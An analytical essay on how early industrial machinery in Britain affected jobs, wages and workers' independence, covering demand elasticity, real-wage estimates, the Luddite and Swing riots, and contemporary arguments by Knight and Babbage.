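In *The Making of the English Working Class*, E. P. Thompson (1963) argued that weavers lost independence, which wage series do not measure. A weaver at home decided when to start and stop work, and when to talk or sing. The family could eat when it chose, however poor the meals were. Weavers thought that anyone who entered a mill became a servant, or a "hand". According to Thompson, a handloom weaver and his wife on the edge of starvation still considered themselves above a domestic servant, whose standard of living was slowly improving.

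Thompson reprints a description of mill life that a cotton spinner published during an 1818 strike in Manchester. The spinner wrote that employers locked the workers in hot rooms until night and allowed them three-quarters of an hour for dinner. Anyone a few minutes late lost a quarter of a day's pay. The large employers had also agreed not to hire a worker who had left another master over wages. Thompson grants that this is one side's account of a dispute, but he uses it to show that hours, discipline and dependence on one employer troubled the workers as much as pay.

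He distinguished between the standard of living, which we can measure in goods, and a way of life, which we can only describe. He thought historians went wrong when they used evidence about one to draw conclusions about the other, because people "may consume more goods and become less happy or less free". Handloom weavers' standard of living and way of life both got worse, so the distinction matters less for them than for their children, who might earn more in a factory than their parents did at the loom and still have less control over their day.

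By the 1830s, though, weavers had less independence in practice than Thompson's description suggests. A weaver who had to work 16 hours to buy oatmeal and potatoes could seldom choose when to stop. Some owed their employers so much for advances on their pay that they could never get free. Even before the decline, many weavers had worked for a master weaver, who kept about a third of the price of the cloth.

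In 1820 a handloom weaver earned 25 pence a week less than a factory worker, and in 1830 about 45 pence less. If weavers could have had factory jobs and refused them, the independence of working at home was worth at least the difference to them, which in 1830 was more than half of what they earned. But the gap doesn't measure the value of independence to a weaver whom no factory would hire, because he had no better offer.

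## When cheaper goods bring more jobs and higher pay

The British cotton industry added workers while handloom weavers' pay collapsed. According to figures that Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce, it had 274,000 factory workers and handloom weavers in 1806 and 366,000 in 1820, and average weekly pay across the industry fell from 200 pence to 108 over the same years. Jobs and pay can move in opposite directions, so they need separate explanations. The number of jobs depends mainly on how much more people buy when the price falls. Pay also depends on how much an extra worker adds to output, and on whether workers can bargain for a share of it.

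### How much more people buy

Suppose each worker makes A yards of cloth a day. If the daily wage stays the same and competition keeps the price in line with the cost of labour, doubling A halves the price. What happens to jobs then depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by 1 per cent. Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, sets out the reasoning. The price falls in proportion to A, so sales rise as Aᵉ. The industry needs one worker for every A yards it sells, so employment changes as

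Aᵉ ÷ A = Aᵉ⁻¹

If productivity rises tenfold and e is 1.5, employment grows by a factor of the square root of ten, or roughly threefold. If e is 0.5, employment shrinks by the same factor, and about two-thirds of the jobs disappear. If e is exactly 1, employment stays the same.

In this simple model, all spending on cloth goes to wages, so the industry gains jobs whenever total spending on cloth rises. British cotton met this condition in its early decades, growing from about 1 per cent of GDP in the early 1780s to 7 or 8 per cent in 1811–13, even though yarn had become far cheaper. Much of the extra money came from abroad, as cotton goods rose from 6 per cent of British exports in the mid-1780s to 42 per cent in the mid-1810s. Some of the new jobs in Lancashire may therefore have replaced the jobs of spinners and weavers in other countries, but British figures can't show whether they did.

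*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) follows the US cotton textile industry over two centuries. During the nineteenth century, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold. Americans came to buy a hundred times as much cotton cloth, and the number of jobs grew for decades. These figures cover spinners and other production workers as well as weavers. The industry later shrank. American mills that wove cotton and man-made fibres had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports took some of those jobs, especially after the mid-1990s.

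Bessen explains the reversal using an idea from Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who pointed out in 1844 that people put the same good to many uses, some worth much more to them than others. People will pay a high price for the cloth in their first set of clothes, but they will buy cloth for curtains only when it is cheap. In a hypothetical example, one person has uses for 100 yards of cloth, with values spread evenly from nothing to 100 pence a yard. A clothworker earns 100 pence a day, and labour is the only cost of making cloth.

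| Yards a worker makes in a day | Price of a yard | Yards bought | Days of work needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 90 pence | 10 | 9 |
| 1.4 | 70 pence | 30 | 21 |
| 2 | 50 pence | 50 | 25 |
| 3.3 | 30 pence | 70 | 21 |
| 10 | 10 pence | 90 | 9 |

While cloth is expensive, each price cut makes many more uses worthwhile, and the total amount of work increases. Once the price falls below 50 pence, most of the valuable uses are already covered. People still buy more when the price drops further, but not enough to make up for the labour saved.

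Bessen fitted a curve of this general kind to the American data. He estimates an elasticity of 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995, but calls both figures very rough. At those elasticities, a 1 per cent price cut would have raised sales by about 2 per cent in 1810 and by almost nothing in 1995.

The curve's close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because cloth got cheaper and Americans got richer for most of the two centuries, and any smooth curve of about the right shape would fit such steady trends. Bessen's reasons for stressing price over income are more persuasive. American output per head rose thirtyfold between 1810 and 2011, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold. Sales also began rising rapidly just after the power loom reached American mills in 1814.

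Population growth also raised cloth sales. The hundredfold rise in sales is presumably for the whole country, which had about fourteen times as many people in 1900 as in 1800. If so, each person bought roughly seven times as much cloth, while productivity rose thirtyfold. With a constant population, the industry would have lost jobs over the century as a whole, even if it gained them in the first few decades. Bessen's job estimates do allow for population, but simply comparing the thirtyfold rise with the hundredfold one overstates how much cheap cloth increased employment.

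The formula also assumes that the price falls as fast as the labour needed for each unit. The price of American nails fell more slowly than that. Before 1850, output per worker rose about eightfold, while the real price only roughly halved. To keep the same number of workers employed, sales would have had to rise eightfold when the price halved, which would have required an elasticity of 3.

People must also still be needed for part of the work. Bessen argues that they nearly always are. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, he finds only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. But in Britain, hand spinning and handloom weaving both almost vanished as trades while the textile industry grew. Between 1831 and 1862, British cotton factories gained 265,000 workers and handloom weaving lost 237,000. A count of jobs in the whole industry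 would show only the net gain of 28,000.

Bessen also tested the idea on computers. If people already have most of the manufactured goods they want, computers should eliminate more jobs in manufacturing than in other industries. From 1984 to 2007, greater computer use was associated with job losses in manufacturing and a weak rise in employment in other industries. However, he inferred the difference in demand between manufacturing and other industries from the history of textiles, steel and cars, so the result is consistent with his explanation but doesn't rule out others.

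### What an extra worker adds

Growing sales explain why an industry hires more workers, but not how much it pays them. In a competitive market, an employer will pay a worker no more than the value that worker adds to output. Economists call this the marginal product of labour. The average product is total output divided by the number of workers. People who expect higher productivity to raise wages are usually thinking of the average product and assume that the marginal product rises with it. Acemoglu and Johnson, drawing on models that Acemoglu built with the economist Pascual Restrepo, argue that automation can raise the average product without raising the marginal product.

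A machine can raise workers' average output while reducing the output lost when one of them leaves. In a hypothetical workshop, ten nailers each spend half the day shaping shanks and half putting heads on them, and each makes 100 nails a day. If one leaves, the owner loses 100 nails a day. The owner then sells the forges and buys a machine that does all the shaping, up to 1,600 shanks a day. A nailer who only makes heads can finish 200 nails a day, so eight nailers can keep up with the machine. If all ten stay, they average 160 nails each, but if one leaves, the other nine can still head every shank and the owner loses no output.

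| | Nails per day | Average per worker | Nails lost if one worker leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten workers, all by hand | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Ten workers, machine shapes the shanks | 1,600 | 160 | 0 |
| The same, but one worker sharpens the blades | 1,800 | 180 | 200 |

In the second row the owner can dismiss two people, whose need for work will hold down the pay of the other eight. The two could set up their own forges and make 100 nails a day as before, but they would have to sell them at the price of machine-made nails. The handloom weavers were in much the same position.

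The last row adds a new task, a kind of work that did not exist before the machine. One worker keeps the blades sharp, which lets the machine shape 1,800 shanks, and the other nine are just enough to head them. If any of the ten leaves, the owner loses 200 nails, twice as many as when workers made nails by hand.

A second machine would also have helped, because the owner would then have needed sixteen people to make the heads. So cheap machinery can be good for wages. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that average and marginal product rise together if doubling all the inputs doubles output and the cost of capital stays the same however much employers want. Employers then keep adding machines until they are short of workers. Wages are more at risk when capital is scarce, or when the machine is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces.

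In real workshops, labour's share of output seldom falls to zero. If workers earn their marginal product, their pay equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share. A machine that cuts that share from two-thirds to a half must raise output per worker by a third to keep pay from falling.

Acemoglu and Johnson think new tasks for workers were few in Britain until railway building began in the 1830s, and became widespread only after about 1850. Railways and heavy industry then needed people for work that nobody had done before. Factories hired more designers, repairers, maintenance workers and clerks. American methods, which used standard parts, gave less skilled workers technical jobs. Cotton factory workers' real pay rose little between about 1820 and 1850, which is consistent with this dating.

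Some new tasks did come earlier. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) describes how cotton mills needed people who could cut gears and make accurate rollers and spindles. From the 1770s, newspapers carried many advertisements for smiths, watchmakers and toolmakers. In 1791 the engineer John Rennie complained that the cotton trade's high wages had drawn away many of London's best clockmakers and instrument makers. This kind of demand raises pay, but it was for skilled metalworkers, who were few compared with spinners or weavers.

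Nobody has counted the new tasks in this period, and it would be hard to do because minding a power loom could be called either a new task or the remains of an old one. The date of 1850 is therefore a judgement about the general course of events. The outcome is clearer over a longer period. *The Past and Future of Work* (Schneider and Vipond, 2023) says that more jobs have been created than destroyed over the past two hundred years, although some workers spent time unemployed or saw their skills lose value.

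### Who could claim a share

Suppose each nailer in the workshop with the sharp blades adds 200 nails a day and could earn the value of 100 somewhere else. The nailer and the employer both gain from any wage between those two amounts, and they settle the exact wage by bargaining. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that British workers were in a weak position to bargain. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. Parliament banned unions from 1799 to 1824, and the authorities did not enforce the law against employers who acted together. Voting and union rights spread later in the century, and Acemoglu and Johnson credit these reforms, along with new tasks, for the better wages in that period.

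Their account is plausible, but workers could bargain only for the gains their employers kept. Where anyone could set up as a manufacturer, competition lowered prices, so much of the gain from a machine went to buyers. The small cotton employers around Bolton who sold cloth at a loss and went bankrupt had little extra money for a union to demand. A union probably also could not have kept up pay rates in a trade as easy to enter as handloom weaving.

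The timing of the vote doesn't fit very well either. Most historians agree that real wages were rising steadily by the late 1830s, but the reform of 1832 had mainly given votes to the middle class, and most working men in the towns couldn't vote until 1867. The end of the ban on unions came early enough to have helped. But railways, new kinds of work and stronger unions all arrived within a few decades of one another, so we can't work out from national wage figures how much each contributed.

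### The dispute over real wages

Economic historians have long disagreed about whether British workers as a whole gained anything before the 1830s. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson claimed that real wages had nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850, but in 1998 Charles Feinstein estimated a rise of only 12 per cent between 1780 and 1840. Gregory Clark later produced more optimistic estimates of real wages, and Allen then combined what he considered the best parts of Feinstein's and Clark's series.

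All three recent series for real wages show little or no growth before the wars with France ended in 1815. From 1815 to 1851 real wages rose by 21 per cent according to Feinstein, 25 per cent according to Allen and 51 per cent according to Clark. Clark's series begins to rise in the later 1810s, while the other two do not rise until the second half of the 1820s or the 1830s.

Feinstein and Clark have very similar figures for money wages but differ over prices, partly because they give different weights to the things a working family bought.

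| Share of a family's spending, per cent | Feinstein | Clark (2005) | Allen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread and flour | 30 | 18.5 | 28.5 |
| All food and drink | 76 | 67 | 73.5 |
| Clothing | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Rent | 11 | 8 | 11 |

Suppose the price of bread and flour doubles, other prices rise by 20 per cent, and money wages rise by half. With Feinstein's weight for bread, the cost of living rises by 44 per cent and the real wage by 4 per cent. With Clark's weight, the cost of living rises by 35 per cent and the real wage by 11 per cent.

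Clark based his low weight for bread partly on a 1734 pamphlet, which Allen rejected because its author was arguing a political case. Allen also calculated how much wheat the country would have eaten under each set of weights and compared this with the supply. Clark's weight implied less wheat than was supplied and Feinstein's implied more, so Allen chose a weight a little below Feinstein's. Clark later raised his to about 30 per cent.

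Clark and Allen still disagree about the price of bread. Clark estimated it from the price of wheat, because he suspected that bakers had lowered the quality of their bread. Allen used recorded prices for a standard loaf, whose contents were defined by law. He attributed the widening gap between wheat and bread prices to better milling, more competition, and the end in 1757 of a system in which local magistrates had allowed bakers large mark-ups. Clark replied that bakers' costs could not account for the price of bread even after allowing for these changes, so the quality must have changed. Allen's evidence seems better because it records what people paid for a known product. He accepted Clark's rent figures because they too came from actual payments, in this case rents on houses owned by charities. Allen's combined index, in *Pessimism Preserved*, is much closer to Feinstein's than to Clark's.

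The weights also show that cheaper cloth could raise a working family's real wage only slightly. If clothing took 8 per cent of its spending, halving the price of clothes raised its real wage by about 4 per cent. Food took nearly three-quarters, and spinning machines and power looms did not make bread cheaper.

### Gains in the north and losses in the south

A flat national average can also hide large changes in opposite directions. Kelly and colleagues compared farm labourers' wages in 41 English counties in the 1760s and the 1830s, assuming that other unskilled workers in a county earned about the same. Across England, money wages and prices both rose by about 50 per cent, so real wages were flat. But money wages rose by 80 to 90 per cent in the industrialising counties and by only 15 to 25 per cent in the farming ones. Real wages therefore rose by 20 to 27 per cent in the industrialising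 counties and fell by 17 to 23 per cent in the farming ones. The cost of living seems to have been much the same in both groups of counties, so local prices do not explain the difference.

This result depends less on the choice of price index. Acemoglu and Johnson calculate from these county wages that real wages rose nationally by 8 per cent between 1770 and 1833 using Allen's prices, and by 13 per cent using Clark's. Clark's own wage series gives a rise of 40 per cent over the same years, so the choice of wage series also matters over this longer period.

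Machines probably contributed to both the gain and the loss. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) found that industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skills plentiful, mostly in the north. The south, once the centre of the old woollen trade, lost much of it, and farming families there lost their income from hand spinning. Labourers in Lancashire and Wiltshire could therefore have honestly disagreed about whether the machines had done them good.

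The northern gain came with harms that a wage index doesn't measure. In parts of Manchester, 7,095 people shared 33 privies, and death rates in the growing textile towns rose from the 1820s.

### Population and war

Between 1801 and 1831 Britain's population grew from about 10.5 million to 16.3 million, or almost 1.5 per cent a year. More workers competing for jobs, and more people to feed from the same land, would normally push real wages down. *The Race between Population and Technology* (Crafts and Mills, 2020) estimates that England's population could grow by only 0.4 per cent a year before 1760 without lowering real wages, but by 1.5 per cent a year after 1760.

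On that estimate, flat wages in the early nineteenth century were a kind of achievement, because the economy was supporting many more people at the old standard of living. Machines were only part of the reason, since farming, transport and trade were changing too. Population growth was also partly connected to industry. Lancashire's population more than quadrupled between 1761 and 1831, while that of the farming counties of the south and east grew by a quarter to a third, and work in the mills must have drawn many of Lancashire's newcomers.

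War and bad harvests made food expensive between 1793 and 1815, and money wages were slow to follow prices. Northumberland coal hewers' daily earnings rose from 2.75 shillings around 1800 to 3.37 in 1813–14, then dropped to 2.70 by 1822. Real wages will seem to have risen by the 1820s if measured from a year when bread was expensive, and may seem to have fallen if measured from a year when it was cheap. But the war can't directly explain why real wages in Allen's and Feinstein's series stayed flat for another ten years after it ended.

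## Machine breaking, petitions and the government's response

Workers who lost income to machines, or expected to, petitioned Parliament, went on strike, sent threatening letters and broke machines, often in the same dispute. Their demands varied by trade, and few of them wanted to get rid of machinery altogether.

### Lancashire's spinners and weavers

Crowds around Blackburn and Bolton burned some of the first spinning jennies in 1768 and 1769. Griffin writes in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that this resistance soon faded because the growing cotton trade provided other work for people the jennies displaced. The larger jennies of the late 1770s provoked more violence. In 1779 a crowd attacked Arkwright's mill at Birkacre, near Chorley. Two of the attackers died of gunshot wounds and a third drowned, but the crowd came back and destroyed the mill.

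The rioters spared jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and broke larger ones, which suited only factories, as Hobsbawm pointed out in *The machine breakers* (1952). Lancashire's cotton spinners made a similar distinction when they petitioned Parliament in 1780, saying that jennies were in the hands of the poor and the patent machines mostly in the hands of the rich. The owners of small jennies were already taking work from women who spun on wheels, so the petitioners were defending one machine against another. Parliament did not restrict the patent machines.

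Cotton weavers later asked for a legal minimum wage. One petition reportedly had more than 130,000 signatures, when the trade had fewer than 200,000 handloom weavers. A Commons committee heard their complaints in 1808, but a minimum wage bill failed that May. Weavers then held mass meetings in Manchester, where soldiers shot two of them dead. A strike of about a fortnight won them a 20 per cent rise, but employers began cutting pay again when trade slackened in late 1810.

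### The Nottinghamshire knitters

The Luddite attacks began in the villages around Nottingham in early 1811. War had closed European and American markets to British goods, and bad harvests had made food expensive. The attackers signed their letters as Ned Ludd, a stocking knitter's apprentice who was said to have flattened the needles of his frame with a hammer.

Knitters had used stocking frames for about two hundred years, and most rented theirs from hosiers, the trade's putting-out merchants. They complained about wage cuts, payment in goods, untrained workers and, above all, "cut-ups", which were cheap stockings cut and sewn from flat cloth. An ordinary frame made a stocking in one shaped piece, but hosiers had cut-ups made from cloth knitted on wide frames. Women and apprentices could do this work with little training, and the knitters believed that poor stockings would ruin the trade's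 reputation.

In February 1811 knitters at Arnold disabled some frames by taking out the jack-wires. They left the wires in local churches, to be returned if the owners behaved. When this failed, they broke 50 or 60 frames on 11 March. Two weeks later the hosiers recommended that everyone pay the old rates for properly made stockings, and the attacks died down until the autumn.

Frame-breaking resumed when trade got worse and many hosiers ignored the agreed rates. At Bulwell in November, a hosier's defenders shot one attacker dead. The rest forced their way in and broke all the wide frames but left the ordinary ones alone, according to Randall's *'Engines of Mischief'* (2006). By the end of January, attackers were breaking nearly 100 frames a week.

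The Luddite knitters' quarrel was mainly about wages, quality and who could enter the trade. The *Nottingham Review* explained that they broke frames "not for being upon any new construction" but for the worthless goods made on them. Knitters had long used wide frames for other goods without dispute, although some observers, including the Duke of Newcastle, called the wide frame a new machine. The Luddites also came to break ordinary frames where the owner paid low rates or employed women.

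### The Yorkshire croppers

In Yorkshire, the croppers objected to the machines themselves. They finished woollen cloth by raising its nap, or surface fibres, and cutting it level with heavy hand shears. The gig mill raised the nap by machine, and the shearing frame cut it. The croppers had tried to get old laws enforced against the gig mill, but Parliament repealed those laws in 1809.

From February 1812 groups of Luddites with blackened faces broke into workshops around Huddersfield. One small employer, James Brook of Honley, had bought a shearing frame and then taken it apart because he feared an attack. They smashed the pieces and left his hand shears alone, but at a larger Huddersfield workshop they destroyed thirty pairs of shears. By early April most small employers had lost their frames or taken them down.

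Large mills kept their machines, so the small employers still had to compete with them. About 300 people wrecked machinery at a mill in Horbury on 9 April. Three days later, William Cartwright, the owner of Rawfolds mill, and soldiers drove off an attack there and fatally wounded two of the attackers. Some croppers then shot at Cartwright and missed, but on 27 April they murdered another manufacturer, William Horsfall.

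### The Lancashire power looms

Weavers in Lancashire and Cheshire attacked power looms during a spring when people there also rioted over food and politics. At Stockport, more than 3,000 people marched on a weaving factory and destroyed its looms. At Middleton, armed defenders and troops fought off attacks on Daniel Burton's mill over two days. The people killed in the fighting with the troops included miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier as well as two cotton workers, so support went beyond the trade. Some days later, Burton's firm announced that it would stop using its looms.

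On 24 April rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam looms, costing its owners more than £6,000. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms a year later, so the fire was a large loss for a new industry. Because so few looms were in use, the weavers were mainly trying to prevent losses they had not yet suffered.

### Soldiers, hangings and the law of 1812

By May 1812 the army had about 7,000 men in and around Manchester, 4,000 in the Midlands and nearly 2,000 in Yorkshire. That is close to Hobsbawm's total of 12,000, which he says was far more than Wellington took to Portugal in 1808. Randall cites an estimate of 35,000, including the local militia.

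The government had also introduced a bill to make frame breaking punishable by death. The maximum penalty until then was 14 years' transportation to a penal colony. As Hansard records, the bill covered stocking frames, lace frames and other machines in the knitting trade. It therefore gave no extra protection to shearing frames or power looms.

Lord Byron, the poet, opposed the bill to make frame-breaking punishable by death in his first speech to the House of Lords, on 27 February 1812. "Will you erect a gibbet in every field and hang up men like scarecrows?" he asked. According to Hansard, he said that on the day he left Nottinghamshire, he heard that forty frames had been broken the evening before. He condemned the violence but blamed it on extreme poverty, which he traced mainly to eighteen years of war. He said the wide frames might have done workers no harm while trade was good, but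 now the goods were rotting in warehouses. He wanted an inquiry before Parliament passed the bill.

Byron also made the practical objection that people who would not inform on their neighbours when the penalty was transportation were even less likely to do so when it was death. Lord Liverpool, who moved the bill for the government, had already argued that terror would deter people whom lesser punishments did not. But Nottingham's town clerk, who opposed the Luddites, had just told the Home Office that his own informants had said they would stop helping him if their evidence could get someone hanged.

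The bill became law in March. That month the Nottingham court convicted five frame breakers, but it had to try them under the old law and sentenced them to transportation. Randall thinks the Act was useless for prosecutions but, together with the extra troops, frightened people in the Midlands. The attacks there had largely stopped by the end of April.

The worst executions were in Yorkshire, where the new Act did not cover the croppers' machines. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York, three for Horsfall's murder and the others for the attack on Rawfolds or for robbery. Isolated attacks on machines continued elsewhere until 1816.

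### Bargaining, custom and revolt

Hobsbawm called much machine breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters worked in scattered cottages, had no strike fund and could not easily stop others from taking their work. Breaking a frame stopped production whether or not the neighbours supported the strike. In 1814 Nottingham's town clerk said that breaking frames was perhaps the most effective way to put pressure on the hosiers who rented them out. Nailers used the same method in 1842 when they slashed the bellows of men who were still working.

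This is a good description of Nottinghamshire, where the attacks eased when hosiers offered better rates and resumed when they broke their promises. The croppers, however, had nothing to bargain over, because a shearing frame would end their trade whatever the employer paid. Hobsbawm accepted that some wrecking was a direct attack on labour-saving machines, but thought this surprisingly rare.

Thompson put more weight on law and custom. In a passage that Randall quotes, he placed Luddism "at the crisis-point in the abrogation of paternalist legislation", when Parliament was replacing old protections with free markets against workers' wishes. The knitters believed that a royal charter from Charles II allowed them to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods. After the attacks, they collected over 10,000 signatures in a few days for a bill to regulate their trade. Their leader, Gravener Henson,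 wrote that their only opponents were "Dr Smith's Disciples", meaning the followers of Adam Smith. The House of Lords rejected the bill.

Hobsbawm and Thompson can both be right about the knitters, because Hobsbawm's explanation is about method and Thompson's is about what people thought they were entitled to. Thompson's explanation also fits the croppers, who turned to violence after losing the legal argument. Cotton weaving had grown too recently to have such an old code, though Randall argues that newcomers to the trade soon acquired a sense of customary rights.

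Thompson went further and described Luddism as close to a revolutionary movement. The historian Malcolm Thomis saw little connection with revolutionary politics. J. R. Dinwiddy later found that industrial and political protest became entangled in the northern counties, but not in the Midlands. Dinwiddy's reading seems the safest, since much of the evidence for plots came from spies, whose reports often contradicted one another.

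In the preface to his book, Thompson also objected to judging people only by whether later events proved them right. The croppers could have been right about their own interests even if the country, or their grandchildren, gained from the machine.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The Luddite attacks came during a war, a slump and a food shortage, which makes it hard to tell how much of the unrest machines caused. The Swing riots of 1830–32, named after threatening letters signed "Swing", are a better test because they took place across thousands of farming parishes, only some of which had threshing machines.

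Threshing separates grain from its husks. Labourers did it by hand in winter, when farms had little other work, and it provided up to half of their winter income. Horse-powered machines made each worker about five times as productive. In the second half of 1830 alone, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines. They also burned farm property and demanded higher wages.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots by mapping both across 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned the machines. Some advertised farms for sale or rent, and others listed a manufacturer's customers. They found further locations in official surveys of farming. For the riots, they used a database other researchers had compiled from court records and newspapers.

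Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 per cent of those without. This doesn't prove that machines caused riots, because some other local condition might have encouraged both the use of machines and rioting. Farmers who feared riots might also have avoided buying machines, in which case these figures would understate the machines' effect.

Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type, which they expected to affect how many machines a parish had but to have no other connection with riots. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers preferred to grow wheat on lighter soils because heavy clay was hard to work. Parishes on heavy clay should then have had fewer machines and, if machines caused unrest, fewer riots.

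After allowing for population, region, distance from the first riots and several other differences, a parish entirely on heavy soil had about 0.033 fewer recorded machines and about 0.214 fewer riots than one with no heavy soil. If soil affected riots only through machines, each machine led to about 6.5 extra riots (0.214 divided by 0.033).

That is too large to take literally, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots. The estimate is too high mainly because the newspapers missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had appeared in the advertisements. If the advertisements included one machine in nine, as this suggests, the effect of each actual machine was closer to 0.7 riots. This correction is rough, but the result is still more than twice the parish average.

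The conclusion also depends on soil having no other effect on riots. Caprettini and Voth found that parishes on heavy and light soil had similar occupations, population density and spending on the poor. Earlier unrest was also similar, but this check is fairly weak because the newspaper search found fewer than 700 incidents between 1758 and 1829. Wheat-growing parishes may have suffered more from the poor harvest of 1830, and none of these checks would reveal that. The case for a causal effect is good, but its size is uncertain.

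Machines were also only one of several causes. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, which needs a dry forest as well as a match. The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those nearby, presumably because labourers near a town could look for work there. The link was stronger, too, where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers had once kept animals. These comparisons don't use the soil method, so they are only suggestive.

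A study of farm labourers can show that a labour-saving machine can cause unrest across a large area, but not why craft workers broke machines. Threshing took little training, while croppers stood to lose a skill that had given them good pay and a strong union. Nottinghamshire knitters attacked a kind of machine that they used themselves. The result about nearby towns is the most likely to apply to crafts, because handloom weavers also had few other jobs to go to, but nobody has tested it on them in this way.

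### What resistance achieved

The economic historian Joel Mokyr sees resistance to machinery as a serious threat to economic growth. In his view, people who stood to lose from inventions have often blocked them, and Britain industrialised partly because its government refused to let this happen. Hobsbawm, a Marxist with far more sympathy for the machine breakers, agreed that the government mattered, writing that innovating manufacturers had most of public opinion against them and succeeded with the help of the state.

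Resistance delayed the use of machines in some places. Riots in 1776 and 1781 kept spinning jennies from spreading in Somerset until the late 1780s. Wiltshire's cloth finishers burned mills and employers' property in 1802, and most employers there waited several years before using gig mills and shearing frames. The Swing riots had the longest effect, as threshing machines did not return to general use in many districts until the start of the 1840s. The abstract of an earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reports that patenting also slowed for decades in the areas that had riots, but the published article does not include this result.

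Some employers welcomed the delay. Hobsbawm cites a Wiltshire official who reported in 1830 that farmers were putting their threshing machines out in the open for the rioters to break. Many small farmers could not afford a machine and had to compete with larger farmers who could.

Resistance did not stop a machine that was clearly profitable and already widespread. In April 1826 rioters in Lancashire broke about 1,000 power looms in three days, but three years later Britain had 55,500. Districts that kept machines out also had to compete with those that let them in. Fear of the Norwich weavers supposedly discouraged manufacturers from bringing machines to the city, and by 1816 competition from Yorkshire's mechanised industry had put most of East Anglia's cloth workers out of work. Keeping machines out did not save Norwich's trade, though the city might have lost it even with them.

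The gains in pay were short-lived. Nottingham hosiers raised some rates in 1811, and farmers raised wages during the Swing riots, but many employers cut pay again once the danger had passed. Workers had done better in the eighteenth century. After West Country weavers rioted in 1726 and 1727, Parliament approved an agreement that gave them most of what they wanted. *Machine-Breaking in England and France* likewise finds that direct action often led officials to make employers grant concessions that favoured custom.

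By 1812 Parliament would no longer make such concessions. The Luddites had asked for regulation, but the government sent soldiers and Parliament created a new capital offence. The punishments after the Swing riots were also harsh, with 19 people hanged and 505 transported to the penal colony in Tasmania. But some landowners also began to let plots of land to labourers. Caprettini and Voth cite research that connects the riots to the parliamentary reform of 1832, though few labourers gained the vote from it.

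## How contemporaries argued for and against machinery

In the winter of the Swing riots, the London publisher Charles Knight set out to persuade labourers that machines were good for them. He wrote *The Results of Machinery* (1831) as an address to the working men of the United Kingdom, and its subtitle gave those results as "cheap production and increased employment". It was published anonymously for the Society for the Diffusion of Useful Knowledge, a group of politicians and educators who wanted cheap reading for the working classes. It cost a shilling, about a fifth of what many handloom weavers then earned in a week, and had sold 50,000 copies by 1845.

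Knight and others defended machinery with an argument in four steps. Machines cut the cost of making a good. Competition forces manufacturers to pass the saving on to buyers. Buyers then buy more of the good or spend the savings on something else. This extra spending creates work for the people the machines displaced. Few people disputed the first step, and most of the argument was about the last.

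### Knight, Babbage and Ure

Knight's main example was the book his reader was holding. In the passage that History of Information's *In Response to the Swing Riots* reprints, he wrote that one early printer could do the work of at least 200 copyists, but that a thousand printed books sold where one written book had sold before. By those figures, printing would have employed five times as many people as copying had. Knight put the increase at a hundredfold or more, because he also counted typefounders, papermakers and bookbinders. He gave no source for these numbers.

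He then worked out what his own book would cost without printing. Writing out one copy would take a copyist ten days and cost 30 shillings, so each copy would have to sell for £2 instead of a shilling. If readers spent the same total, they would buy 250 copies instead of 10,000.

Readers spend £500 in both cases. With written copies, £375 of that goes to the copyists. With printed copies, about £167 goes on paper, at shop prices, and about twenty printers, the binders, the publisher and the booksellers share the rest. Readers gain because they get forty times as many books, but 250 copyists lose their work to the printers. Knight's figures don't show whether workers as a group get more or less of the £500.

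Knight's most recent case was engraving on steel, which came in around 1824. A steel plate could print 20,000 copies and a copper one only 1,000, so people expected the new plates to ruin the engravers. According to Knight, engravers had never been so numerous or so prosperous, because so many new buyers bought the cheap prints. He didn't say how many engravers there were, but his account is plausible because sales of cotton cloth grew in the same way when it first became cheap.

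About the copyists he said only that they "had to turn their hands to some other trade, it is true". He added that machines had a similar good effect in almost all trades "sooner or later". He did not name the other trade or say how long the good effect would take, and a thresher reading this in 1831 would have wanted to know both.

The mathematician Charles Babbage explained the second step more carefully in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), using an invented example to argue that Britain should allow exports of machinery. A manufacturer with a better machine at first sells at the old price and keeps the savings as profit, then lowers the price to sell more. A foreign rival tries to keep up by working harder and economising, but when that fails he has to copy the machine. The example isn't evidence, but cotton manufacturers did undercut one another in much this way.

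Babbage also pointed to the new work of making machinery. Many thousands of men around Manchester did this work, and they were more skilled and better paid than the people who used the machines. He thought the makers might one day outnumber the users. But there were then many hundreds of thousands of users, so few displaced workers could have become machine makers even if they had had the skill.

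Babbage was more cautious than Knight on the fourth step. He asked whether workers were better off being replaced by a machine suddenly or slowly. He thought sudden replacement caused more hardship but for less time, because workers who saw they couldn't compete would learn other work. The Black Country nailers and the handloom weavers were replaced slowly, and competed with machines for decades by accepting lower pay. Babbage also noted that a machine that requires less skill lets more people into a trade, so pay can fall even if the number of jobs does not. He wrote that whether machines put people out of work at all depended on facts that "have not yet been collected".

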